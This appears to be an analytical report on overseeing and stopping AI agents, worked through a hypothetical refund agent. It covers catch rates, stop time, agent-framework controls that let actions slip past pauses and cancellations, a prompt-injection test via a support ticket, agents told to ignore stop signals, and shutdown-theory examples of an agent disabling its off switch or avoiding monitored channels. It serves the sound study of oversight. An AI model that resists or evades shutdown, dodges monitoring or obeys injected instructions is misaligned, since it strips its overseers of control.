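The new figure of 2% represents about two of 105 firms, so one more or fewer would change it by half. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reported that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% made decisions fully autonomously. The matching 2% figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same, because the earlier survey counted uses of all kinds of AI, whereas the new one counts firms that have agents. A bank with one broadly autonomous agent among a hundred adds as much to the new figure as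 a bank whose agents are all broadly autonomous. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector.

Few of these firms would use anything like the refund agent. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to have agents initiating payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the next year. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a broader survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, found more delegation. It reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The gap may be due to the sectors covered, the wording of the questions or real differences in caution.

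All these percentages depend on what firms say about their own supervision. In the British survey, only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. In EY's, 52% of organisations monitored most or all of their agents live. A firm that does not monitor an agent can report what staff were supposed to do, but it has no record of what they did. Market participants have also told the Bank of England that established controls are under strain, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

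### Good performance or absent oversight

Suppose three retailers each have a refund agent that handles 1,200 refunds an hour, and each has ten clerks who must approve every payment. For the table, suppose also that clerks never reject a correct refund and that each wrong refund costs $50.

| Retailer | Wrong refunds the agent proposes per hour | Share that clerks catch | Interventions per hour | Wrong refunds paid per hour | Cost per hour |
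|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good agent, careful clerks | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 | $50 |
| B: poor agent, inattentive clerks | 180 | 5% | 9 | 171 | $8,550 |
| C: good agent, inattentive clerks | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 | $475 |

A and B have the same intervention rate, nine in 1,200 or 0.75%, but B loses 171 times as much money. C has the lowest rate and would look best in a ranking like the one for self-driving cars, even though its clerks do almost nothing. If C's agent became as bad as B's, C's intervention rate would rise only to 0.75%, and a manager might conclude that the clerks were doing their job.

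Such a decline can be hard to see. Shelby describes a failure called silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. His example is a credit-decision model whose applicants gradually change as the firm moves into a new market. The system never goes down, so ordinary monitoring shows no problem. He recommends watching for changes in the inputs, checking whether the outputs are still accurate, and deciding beforehand how much inaccuracy counts as a failure of the service.

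The retailers could have a second team recheck a sample of approved refunds. In a sample of 200, about 29 of the refunds approved by B's clerks would be wrong, while fewer than one in five samples of that size at A would contain any errors. But it is hard to tell A from C by rechecking. Fewer than 1% of C's approved refunds are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain one or two mistakes, and a manager could easily take that as a sign that the clerks are careful. To find out whether the clerks are reading the refunds, the retailer has to know how many wrong refunds they were given to review.

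### Planting known errors

A retailer can test whether its clerks catch wrong refund decisions by planting some. It writes 200 deliberately wrong decisions, such as a second refund for the same order or a refund for something the customer never bought. Over an eight-hour day it mixes these with the 9,600 real ones, which adds about ten minutes to each clerk's work. The payment software blocks the planted refunds, so no money leaves if a clerk approves one. The retailer then counts how many the clerks reject.

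At A, the clerks reject 180 of the 200, a catch rate of 90%. At B and C, they reject ten, or 5%. Dividing the ordinary intervention rate by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many mistakes the agent is making:

- At A, 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10 wrong refunds an hour.
- At B, 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180 an hour.
- At C, 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 an hour.

The test therefore separates all three retailers. With 200 planted errors, the estimates are less certain where clerks catch few of them. The 95% confidence interval for B's catch rate runs from about 3% to 9%, which would put the agent's real mistakes between about 100 and 330 an hour, at least ten times A's figure.

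The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the agent's autonomy. Suppose clerks catch 90% of mistakes in the refunds they read and none in the rest. A catch rate of 5% then implies that B's clerks read about one refund in 18, so roughly 94% of B's refunds go out unchecked.

Airport security services already test their staff this way. Software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. Such a test can mislead if the planted targets are too common. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in pictures made to resemble luggage X-rays. They missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did. A retailer that planted errors in half of its refunds would overestimate its clerks' vigilance on an ordinary day, so it should keep planted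 errors rare.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own. If they are all $5,000 refunds for a pair of socks, a clerk who only glances at the amount will score well. The retailer can copy mistakes the agent has made before, but this won't show whether clerks would catch kinds of mistake that no one has noticed yet. The retailer should also record how many correct refunds the clerks reject, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

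Unless a firm deliberately plants errors, it can count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. EY reports that, among organisations that had reported an incorrect action, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery across most of their agents stopped every incorrect action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. In these figures, an organisation that noticed and stopped one mistake but missed fifty others would count as having stopped them all.

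A retailer with no clerks can plant wrong entries among its agent's completed refunds and time how long it takes someone to notice them. This measures the detection delay, the first part of stop time.

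## How long does it take to stop a system, from first fault to last effect?

Stop time has four parts: detecting the fault, deciding to stop the system, getting the command to it, and letting it finish work already under way. Some definitions leave out the first two. TianPan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a post on a software engineering blog, measures from the decision to stop until the system actually stops. The refund agent in the example below takes four minutes to stop by that definition, but 22 minutes from the start of the fault.

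### The four parts

Suppose a change to the refund agent's instructions makes a quarter of its refunds wrong. No clerk approves the refunds, and the money leaves as soon as the agent sends a payment instruction. The agent accepts requests in batches of 60, and each batch takes three minutes to process. A stop command prevents it from accepting another batch, but it still finishes the current one. The table shows the worst case, in which the command arrives just after the agent has accepted a new batch.

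| Part | Starts with | Ends with | Minutes | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first wrong refund | The first alert or complaint to reach the staff responsible for the agent | 12 | $3,000 |
| Decision | That alert or complaint | Somebody giving the stop command | 6 | $1,500 |
| Command and propagation | The stop command | The last copy of the agent ceasing to accept work | 1 | $250 |
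| Draining | The last copy ceasing to accept work | The last payment, message or record change the agent causes | 3 | $750 |
| Total | | | 22 | $5,500 |

The loss is the rate of harm multiplied by the stop time:

20 refunds a minute × 0.25 wrong × $50 × 22 minutes = $5,500

A switch that worked twice as fast would save 30 seconds, about 2% of the stop time, and $125. Halving the detection time would save six minutes, about 27%, and $1,500. The retailer should therefore improve its monitoring before it buys a faster switch.

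Two firms will get comparable figures only if they use the same start and end events. If the faulty instructions went live at 9:00 and the first wrong refund went out at 9:10, timing in the table starts at 9:10. Staff usually have to work out the start time from the log afterwards. If an alert appears at 9:22 and the manager reads it at 9:26, those four minutes count as decision time. Driving research has a similar problem. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that some studies stop timing when drivers put their hands on the wheel and others when they first consciously steer or brake.

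Multiplying the loss per minute by the whole stop time works here because the agent keeps making mistakes until the end. Suppose the agent stops as soon as the command reaches it, but the payment processor holds every payment for three minutes. The last wrong payment still leaves after 22 minutes, but the first one also left three minutes late, so only 19 minutes' worth of mistakes get through, costing $4,750. If the stop command also cancels the payments on hold, the loss drops to $4,000.

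*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter version of the same idea for AI agents that write software. An agent's code can't go into use until it has passed a review, so a slow human response to a bad change does no harm. If staff find a fault later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state and withdraw it until they have rechecked it. A retailer that held every refund for review would get the same protection.

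The command itself can be slow even when someone only has to click a button. TianPan.co describes a typical arrangement in which the click changes a setting in a central database, a network of servers keeps copies of the setting for 30 to 60 seconds, and each copy of the application checks for changes every 60 seconds. The post gives no measurements for these figures, so a firm would have to time its own system. The delay also grows with the number of copies of the application. If one copy of the refund agent checks the setting once a minute, it picks up a change after 30 seconds on average. With ten copies checking at random moments, the average wait for the last one is about 55 seconds.

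### How long people take

Most research on how quickly people take over from automation uses driving simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control after a warning or a hazard. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer if they were holding a device, and one second less if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so takeover time partly reflects how urgent the situation seems.

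The retailer would need far longer than these times. A driver is already in the seat, whereas the manager who can stop the refund agent may be in a meeting and have to find a computer and log in. But distraction and lack of practice may well slow the manager too.

Harm can also continue after a person takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the danger peaked an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The car needed time to slow down, much as the refund agent needs time to finish its batch.

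Hospital nurses, like the retailer's manager, have other work to do when an alarm sounds. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action. The researchers measured how long nurses who were out of the room took to check on the patient, and compared this with the number of unnecessary alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

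| Unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours | Half of alarms answered within | 90% answered within | 95% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes | 28.9 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes | 69.5 minutes |

Nurses' median response time was slightly shorter after many unnecessary alarms, but their slowest responses took more than twice as long. The bottom row covers only 58 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were.

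The nurses may have been sensibly ignoring alarms that rarely mattered. HealthDay reports that in a later study at the same hospital, half of all alarms took at least 10.4 minutes to answer, but nurses responded to the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. Better information may help nurses choose which alarms to answer. In the 2015 study, they received a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor". *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that made alarms easier to check, and the median response time for alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes. An operator should likewise decide faster when an alert reads "31 customers refunded twice since 9:10" than when it reads "refund agent: warning".

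People can also fail to act when the danger is obvious and anyone may stop the machine. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. This is another reason for the retailer to decide in advance who is responsible for stopping the agent.

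### Why the slowest stops matter

Average stop time is enough to predict the retailer's average loss, because each extra minute costs $250. But it doesn't show how much a single incident could cost. Suppose the manager decides in three minutes nine times out of ten, but the tenth time is away from the phone and takes 33 minutes. The average is still six minutes, but the usual incident now costs $4,750 and the tenth costs $12,250. A retailer that could not afford to lose $10,000 at once would lose more than that in one incident out of ten.

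High percentiles reveal such cases. Only one stop in 20 takes longer than the 95th percentile, for example. Liang and colleagues warn car designers against relying on average takeover times because a substantial minority of drivers need much longer. The retailer also has to calculate percentiles from the total time of each stop. Adding the 95th percentiles of the four parts would usually overstate the total, because all four are seldom slow in the same incident.

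### What machine safety offers

Engineers have long had standards for stopping factory machines. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table lists the definitions from Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, with a suggested equivalent for the refund agent.

| Category | Machine | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power is cut immediately | The retailer cancels the agent's credentials immediately |
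| 1 | The machine stops in a controlled way, then loses power | The agent finishes the refund it is working on, then loses its credentials |
| 2 | The machine stops in a controlled way and keeps its power | The agent pauses and keeps its credentials |

A Category 0 stop is the fastest, but it can interrupt a refund after the payment but before the agent updates the order, and the fallback program may then pay the customer again. A Category 1 stop avoids this but takes a few seconds longer. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, says that Categories 0 and 1 may be used in an emergency but Category 2 may not. That rule suits software too, since a paused agent that still has its credentials could start paying again if somebody restarts its program by mistake.

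According to Schneider Electric, a separate standard, ISO 13850, sets out the functions and design principles of emergency stops, such as the familiar red button. Cutting the power stops a motor, but payments an agent has already queued can still go out, so its emergency stop would also have to reach other companies' systems. Software that keeps acting after a stop would lengthen the draining time.

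Stopping is not always safe, either. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that the safe state for a spinning motor is usually stopped, but not if the motor is on an aeroplane in flight. The refund agent can safely halt for an hour, but an agent that routes emergency calls could not.

Process safety time is perhaps the most useful idea to borrow. EEMUA, an industry association, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure and the resulting hazardous event if the safety system does nothing. The safety system has to act within that time even in the worst conditions. A chemical plant may have a few minutes before a tank overflows. The refund agent has no equivalent of the overflow, because the retailer loses money from the first wrong refund, but the retailer can set a limit on its losses. If it is willing to lose $2,500 in one incident, it has ten minutes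 to stop the agent.

Only some of that time is available for a response. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the industry magazine PTQ, subtracts the time the process takes to reach the level that triggers the safety system. If the retailer's alarm sounds after 20 wrong refunds, four of the ten minutes have already passed. The decision, propagation and draining take another ten minutes, so the retailer would miss its limit by four minutes.

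The last idea is the probability of failure on demand, which IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses for equipment that is rarely called on. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, notes that such equipment spends most of its time on standby. It can therefore break without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers estimate the average probability of failure roughly as

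failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a software update breaks the retailer's off switch once every two years on average. With a test every three months, the switch would fail about 6% of the times somebody needed it. Weekly tests would reduce that to about 0.5%.

The calculation has to cover everything the stop depends on. Honeywell (2017) describes a safety system as sensors that detect the problem, a controller that decides what to do and devices that carry it out. At the retailer, these would be the monitoring software, the manager and the switch. If the software fails 5% of the time, the manager 4% and the switch 1%, and the failures are independent, the stop fails about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the switch alone.

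Engineers estimate failure rates for machine parts from large numbers of similar parts that wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug can make every copy fail at once, so a second copy of the same switch may add no protection. IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on strict development methods to control software faults. The retailer could install two switches that work differently, such as a setting in the agent's own program and a block at the payment processor.

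### What stop drills can prove

In a stop drill, staff stop the running system and record what happens. Suppose the retailer's stop works in all 30 of its drills. If the probability of failure is *p*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than about one time in ten.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication estimate an upper limit on its rate by dividing three by the number of operations. For 30 operations, the limit is 10%. Teaching notes from the University of York use a more cautious two-sided interval, which gives 11.6%.

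Showing that a stop is highly reliable takes many more drills. The retailer would need 59 successes in a row to get the upper bound on the failure probability below 5%, 299 to get it below 1% and nearly 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. The lowest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508 requires a probability of failure on demand below 10%, and the next requires one below 1%. If one of the 30 drills failed, the upper bound would rise to about 15%.

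TianPan.co recommends a drill every quarter. At that rate, 30 drills would take seven and a half years, by which time the retailer would probably have changed the agent, the switch and most of the staff, so the early results would be weak evidence about the current system. The retailer could test the switch automatically every night and have 30 results in a month, but these would cover only propagation and draining. Staff also tend to respond faster in drills they expect than they would in a real incident. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second sooner, though few studies had tested this. To include detection and a realistic decision time, the retailer would have to plant an error without warning the staff on duty.

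The retailer can apply the same statistics to speed by counting a late stop as a failed one. If thirty unannounced drills all finish within ten minutes, the retailer can be 95% confident that no more than about one stop in ten takes longer.

An upper bound is higher than the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using cautious bounds in later decisions can backfire, and that it is better to use everything one knows. If the retailer considered every failure probability equally likely before its 30 drills, its average estimate afterwards would be about 3%. If it budgeted for a 10% failure rate, it would expect about three times as much loss from failed stops as the evidence supports. It should change the estimate again if it knows, for instance, that the same switch has failed at other firms.

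### Automatic triggers and false stops

An automatic trigger stops a system when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person. TianPan.co suggests limits on the number of actions, the error rate or the cost per session. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such triggers can act on warning signs before anyone understands the problem. Triggers can therefore shorten detection and decision, which take 18 of the refund agent's 22 minutes.

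*Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple trigger with AI agents that diagnose the problem first. The system lets wireless experiments run without disturbing a satellite receiver, which was simulated in this study. In ten trials, the agents typically took about 74 seconds to detect interference, choose a remedy, apply it and check that it had worked. The trigger, a simple rule with a prepared response, was designed to act within 200 milliseconds. The researchers measured only its computing time, 0.14 milliseconds on average, and not the complete response.

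A trigger will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Suppose the retailer's monitoring software flags 5% of refunds as suspicious on a normal day and 25% during the fault. At the end of each minute, a trigger counts the flags among the last 20 refunds and stops the agent if there are too many. The table assumes that each refund is flagged independently and that the agent works an eight-hour day. The losses include those incurred during one minute of propagation and three of draining.

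| Flags needed to stop the agent | False stops | Average time to trigger during the fault | Average loss per fault | Faults that cost over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 a day | 1.7 minutes | $1,430 | 0.5% |
| 6 | One every 6 days | 2.6 minutes | $1,650 | 6% |
| 7 | One every 61 days | 4.7 minutes | $2,170 | 24% |
| 8 | One every 730 days | 9.8 minutes | $3,460 | 53% |

With all four settings, the retailer loses less per fault than the $5,500 in the original example. The best choice depends on how often real faults happen and how much a false stop costs. Suppose there is one fault every 60 working days and each false stop costs $300 in staff time and complaints. The seven-flag setting is then cheapest, at about $2,500 every 60 days, compared with $4,500 for six and $23,600 for five. But with seven flags, nearly a quarter of faults would cost more than the retailer's $2,500 limit.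 If that limit is firm, the retailer should choose five or six flags and pay for more false stops.

With a limit of six, there would be nine or ten false stops for every real fault. The manager might get used to restarting the agent without checking, and do so during a real fault. Suspicious refunds also tend to arrive together, as when customers return gifts after Christmas, so a real trigger would probably cause more false stops than the table suggests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. There seem to be no published figures for how often triggers falsely stop AI agents in ordinary use.

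The harm from a false stop also depends on what the trigger does. Perez notes that stopping an escalator without good reason can injure the people on it. In the wireless experiments, shutting down would have ended the work, but the agents blocked only the interfering frequencies and preserved 76% of the achievable data rate. The retailer's trigger could hold suspicious refunds for a clerk and let the rest go through. If the trigger was wrong, a few customers would wait a little longer for their money. But this would work only if the monitoring software flagged most of the wrong refunds, because the agent would still pay the ones the software missed.

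## Does a stop command stop everything, and can the system interfere with it?

The refund agent's stop time of 22 minutes assumes that the agent only finishes its current batch after the stop command. Tests of widely used agent software show that such assumptions can fail, because an action may go ahead while the agent appears to be paused or after the software has reported that it stopped. These are ordinary software faults. A further problem arises if a system chooses its actions to achieve an aim, because switching it off usually prevents it from doing so.

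### What pause, cancel and time-out promise

Many companies build agents on a framework, which is ready-made orchestration code with controls for stopping the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested three such controls in six open-source frameworks. A pause holds an action until a person approves it, a cancellation ends a job, and a time-out ends it after a set period. The frameworks don't formally guarantee what these controls do, but their names and documentation lead people to expect four things:

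- While the agent waits for approval, none of the actions under control takes place.
- An action that a person rejects never takes place.
- When the agent resumes, it doesn't repeat an action it has already taken.
- After the software reports a cancellation or time-out, the job causes no further actions.

Khan wrote small test programs to check each expectation. They contained no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. The programs logged each action at the moment they could no longer take it back, such as when a payment request went through. Khan could then see whether each action happened before or after the stop, and how many times. The table shows the results.

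| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after a cancellation | Acts after a time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Finishes the action, then reports the time-out |

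None of the six met every expectation. The most serious failure, in the first column, happens because frameworks run several branches of a job at once. Suppose one branch of the refund agent asks a clerk to approve a refund while a parallel branch sends the payment. The pause holds only the branch that asked, so the payment goes out even if the clerk quickly clicks "reject".

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out which actions would still run while a workflow was paused for approval. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same branch. So the retailer can protect its payments on LangGraph by making them wait for the approval, but the system could still send an email from a parallel branch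 telling the customer that the money is coming.

Repeated actions have a different cause. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from the beginning, so an agent that pays a customer and then asks for approval within the same step will pay again when it resumes. The frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how a developer wrote the tool. In LangGraph, a tool that Python can interrupt stops cleanly, but the same tool running on a separate thread keeps running after the framework reports the cancellation. The OpenAI software avoids one such problem by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot stop.

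### How often this happens

Khan tested whether real models trigger the first failure by connecting four of them to LangGraph and running each 300 times across three tasks chosen because they were prone to it. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none.

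The 18% is weak evidence about ordinary use. Khan's program put the approval request and the action on parallel branches, so an action was bound to escape whenever the model requested it together with something else. All 215 cases happened this way. How often it happens elsewhere depends on how models group their requests and how developers arrange the branches.

Khan also looked at τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Two models, GPT-4o and Claude, produced 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval, and none of these batches also included a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first and then made one change at a time. GPT-4o put two or more changes in the same batch in nine of its 52 cases, but Claude never did.

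Other tasks trigger the fault. Khan wrote five jobs that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Hidden instructions can also trigger it. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other work in 95 of 100 runs, though Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Across four models, all 121 refunds requested this way went out during the approval pause.

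A search of public bug reports found 13 incidents of the kinds Khan tested. Users reported agents restarting work after a pause and carrying on after a cancellation, but nobody reported an action going ahead while they were deciding whether to approve it. This last fault may be rare, or people who clicked "reject" may not have checked whether the action had already happened.

### A checkpoint outside the framework

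Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions that need approval and refuses rejected actions, duplicates, and anything from a cancelled job. The framework may still issue an action at the wrong moment, but SoundGate keeps it from taking effect. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, no action that should have been held or refused took effect.

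SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it let through all 20 legitimate changes, taking a median of 1.1 milliseconds for each and a maximum of 3.3. The retailer processes a refund every three seconds. Each refund involves a payment, a record change and an email, so SoundGate would add about three milliseconds to it.

The checkpoint could also shorten the refund agent's stop time, because the agent would no longer spend up to three minutes paying the rest of its batch. In the earlier example, this would save up to $750. But the retailer would have to make sure the agent checks whether each payment went through before marking the order as refunded. If SoundGate fails, every action that depends on it also stops.

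SoundGate controls only the actions that developers route through it. If the retailer adds a tool for issuing vouchers and forgets to connect it to SoundGate, vouchers can still go out after a stop. Khan shows that the operating system can block such a tool from reaching the network, so the mistake produces an error instead of an uncontrolled action. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has already let through. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so an independent trial would be valuable.

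### What the standard means by controllability

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system works. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent. A system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller well enough to be controlled, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

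The failures Khan found can violate both conditions. If a cancelled refund agent reports that it has stopped but then sends another payment, the manager is misinformed about its state, and the agent has not stopped as instructed. A fast response on the manager's screen is therefore not enough to show that the agent is controllable.

ISO/IEC treats the part of a system that does the AI work and the part that controls it as separate systems working together. It describes an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out a feasible instruction, for instance because communication has failed. It also counts uncertain states as unsafe, so if the retailer cancels the agent's job but doesn't know whether payments are still going out, it should assume that they are.

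The specification also covers the time, energy and other resources used to control the system, along with any side effects. For the refund agent, side effects would include the correct refunds that customers don't receive because the retailer stopped everything.

### Stopping the right agent

A selective stop halts harmful work but lets legitimate work continue. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) describes KILLBENCH, a test that measures selectivity by giving web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks and 250 legitimate ones. The first of its two scores is the share of harmful tasks on which the agent halts as soon as it encounters a stop signal, before it does any harm. The second is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes when the signal is present.

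The table gives the scores of four stop signals, labelled A to D, for agents running GPT-5.2. Without a signal, the agent completed 78.7% of the legitimate tasks.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted | Legitimate tasks completed | Loss of legitimate work ÷ harmful tasks halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.9% | 0.8% | 1.47 |
| B | 31.9% | 1.6% | 2.42 |
| C | 6.1% | 48.4% | 4.95 |
| D | 50.0% | 22.0% | 1.13 |

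Signal A halted more harmful tasks than any other signal but also ended nearly all legitimate work. Signal D halted almost as many harmful tasks and spared more legitimate work, but it still prevented almost three-quarters of the legitimate work the agent would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet solved selective halting with signals of this type. They ran each test once and measured legitimate work with only one model, so small differences between the signals may not be reliable.

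The last column, which Lee and colleagues call "cost per kill", is less useful than the pair of scores. A signal that halted every agent, harmful or not, would score 78.7 ÷ 100, or 0.79, better than any of the four signals. The ratio also doesn't account for how common harmful tasks are. If one task in 100 were harmful, signal D would end about 112 legitimate tasks for each harmful one it halted.

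An agent may also refuse a harmful task before it encounters the signal, which leaves fewer tasks for the signal to halt. If an agent refuses 40 of 100 harmful tasks by itself and the signal halts 45 of the other 60, the halting rate is 45% of all tasks but 75% of the tasks the agent did not refuse. Lee and colleagues use the second rate as their main measure of how well a signal works.

The retailer can apply the same pair of scores to its own stops. Switching off the faulty refund agent stops all the wrong refunds, but also all the correct ones. Suppose holding suspicious refunds stops 80% of the wrong ones and lets through 95% of the correct ones. The retailer would cut its loss from $250 to $50 a minute, and most customers would still get their money on time. It could hold suspicious refunds first and switch off the agent if the remaining losses were too high.

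KILLBENCH measures whether agents obey a stop signal, which can depend on their instructions. When Lee and colleagues told an agent running Grok-4.3 in advance to ignore stop signals, signal D's halting rate fell from 71% to 31%. The retailer's switch at the payment processor works whether or not the agent obeys.

### Why a system's aims matter

Theories of shutdown usually describe an agent as choosing whichever action it expects to give the highest score. Suppose the refund agent gets one point for each refund and would earn 1,200 points by staying on for the next hour, but none if switched off. If the agent understands this and can change its own off switch, it scores more by disabling the switch, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

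*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. An agent that did nothing would meet the first two, so the difficulty is meeting all three.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They consider an agent that is scored one way in normal operation and another way, which rewards shutting down, once somebody presses a button. If the two scores differ, the agent can gain by interfering with the button. The refund agent gets 1,200 points in normal operation, so it would gain 100 by preventing the press if shutting down earned 1,100,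 or by causing the press if shutting down earned 1,300.

One proposed remedy pays the agent exactly what it expects to lose. If *p* is the probability that somebody presses the button, the agent's expected score is

*p* × 1,200 + (1 − *p*) × 1,200 = 1,200

The result is the same for every value of *p*, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it would skip repairing a broken button if the repair took a minute and meant processing 20 fewer refunds. It might also start a second program that ignores the button. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this in its mathematical model by separating the agent's decision to obey from whether the agent and any subagents have shut down.

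Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements. Their analysis assumes an agent that consistently maximises a known score. The main objection to applying the analysis to current language models is that developers train these models on examples and feedback rather than writing such a score into them. A model's behaviour may therefore be less consistent than the theory assumes, and harder to predict.

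### Learning to avoid interruption

An agent could also learn from past interruptions to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in agents that learn by trial and error while people sometimes override their actions. An agent is "safely interruptible" if, in the long run, these interruptions don't change what it learns to do.

Suppose the refund agent can process a job through a monitored or an unmonitored channel, and a finished job earns ten points in either. Managers interrupt half the jobs in the monitored channel, and interrupted jobs earn nothing. An agent that learns from the average result of each choice will value the monitored channel at five points and start to avoid it. An agent that values each channel by the best actions it could take afterwards will still value both at ten.

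Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard learning method, works in the second way and is safely interruptible under their conditions. Sarsa, another standard method, is not safely interruptible, but they described a simple change that makes it so. The proof requires that the agent keep exploring its options and that interruptions leave it enough chances to do so.

The main limitation is that the theory assumes the interruption mechanism works. It covers only what an agent learns from being overridden, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent able to break the mechanism won't do so for some other reason. Its guarantee also applies only after a great deal of learning, so the agent may still avoid interruption before then.

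### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suggests that an agent trying to do what is best for a human may have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what the human wants. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the refund agent is considering a refund for everybody affected by a late delivery. There is a 60% chance that this would be worth +10 to the retailer and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. The manager knows which is true and always makes the better choice. The agent's three options are worth:

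- Acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the manager allows the good refund and prevents the bad one. If the agent disabled its off switch, it would lose the benefit of the manager's knowledge.

That benefit shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. The table keeps the same two outcomes but changes the chance that the refund is good. The last column compares deferring with the better of the other two options.

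| Chance that the refund is good | Act without asking | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
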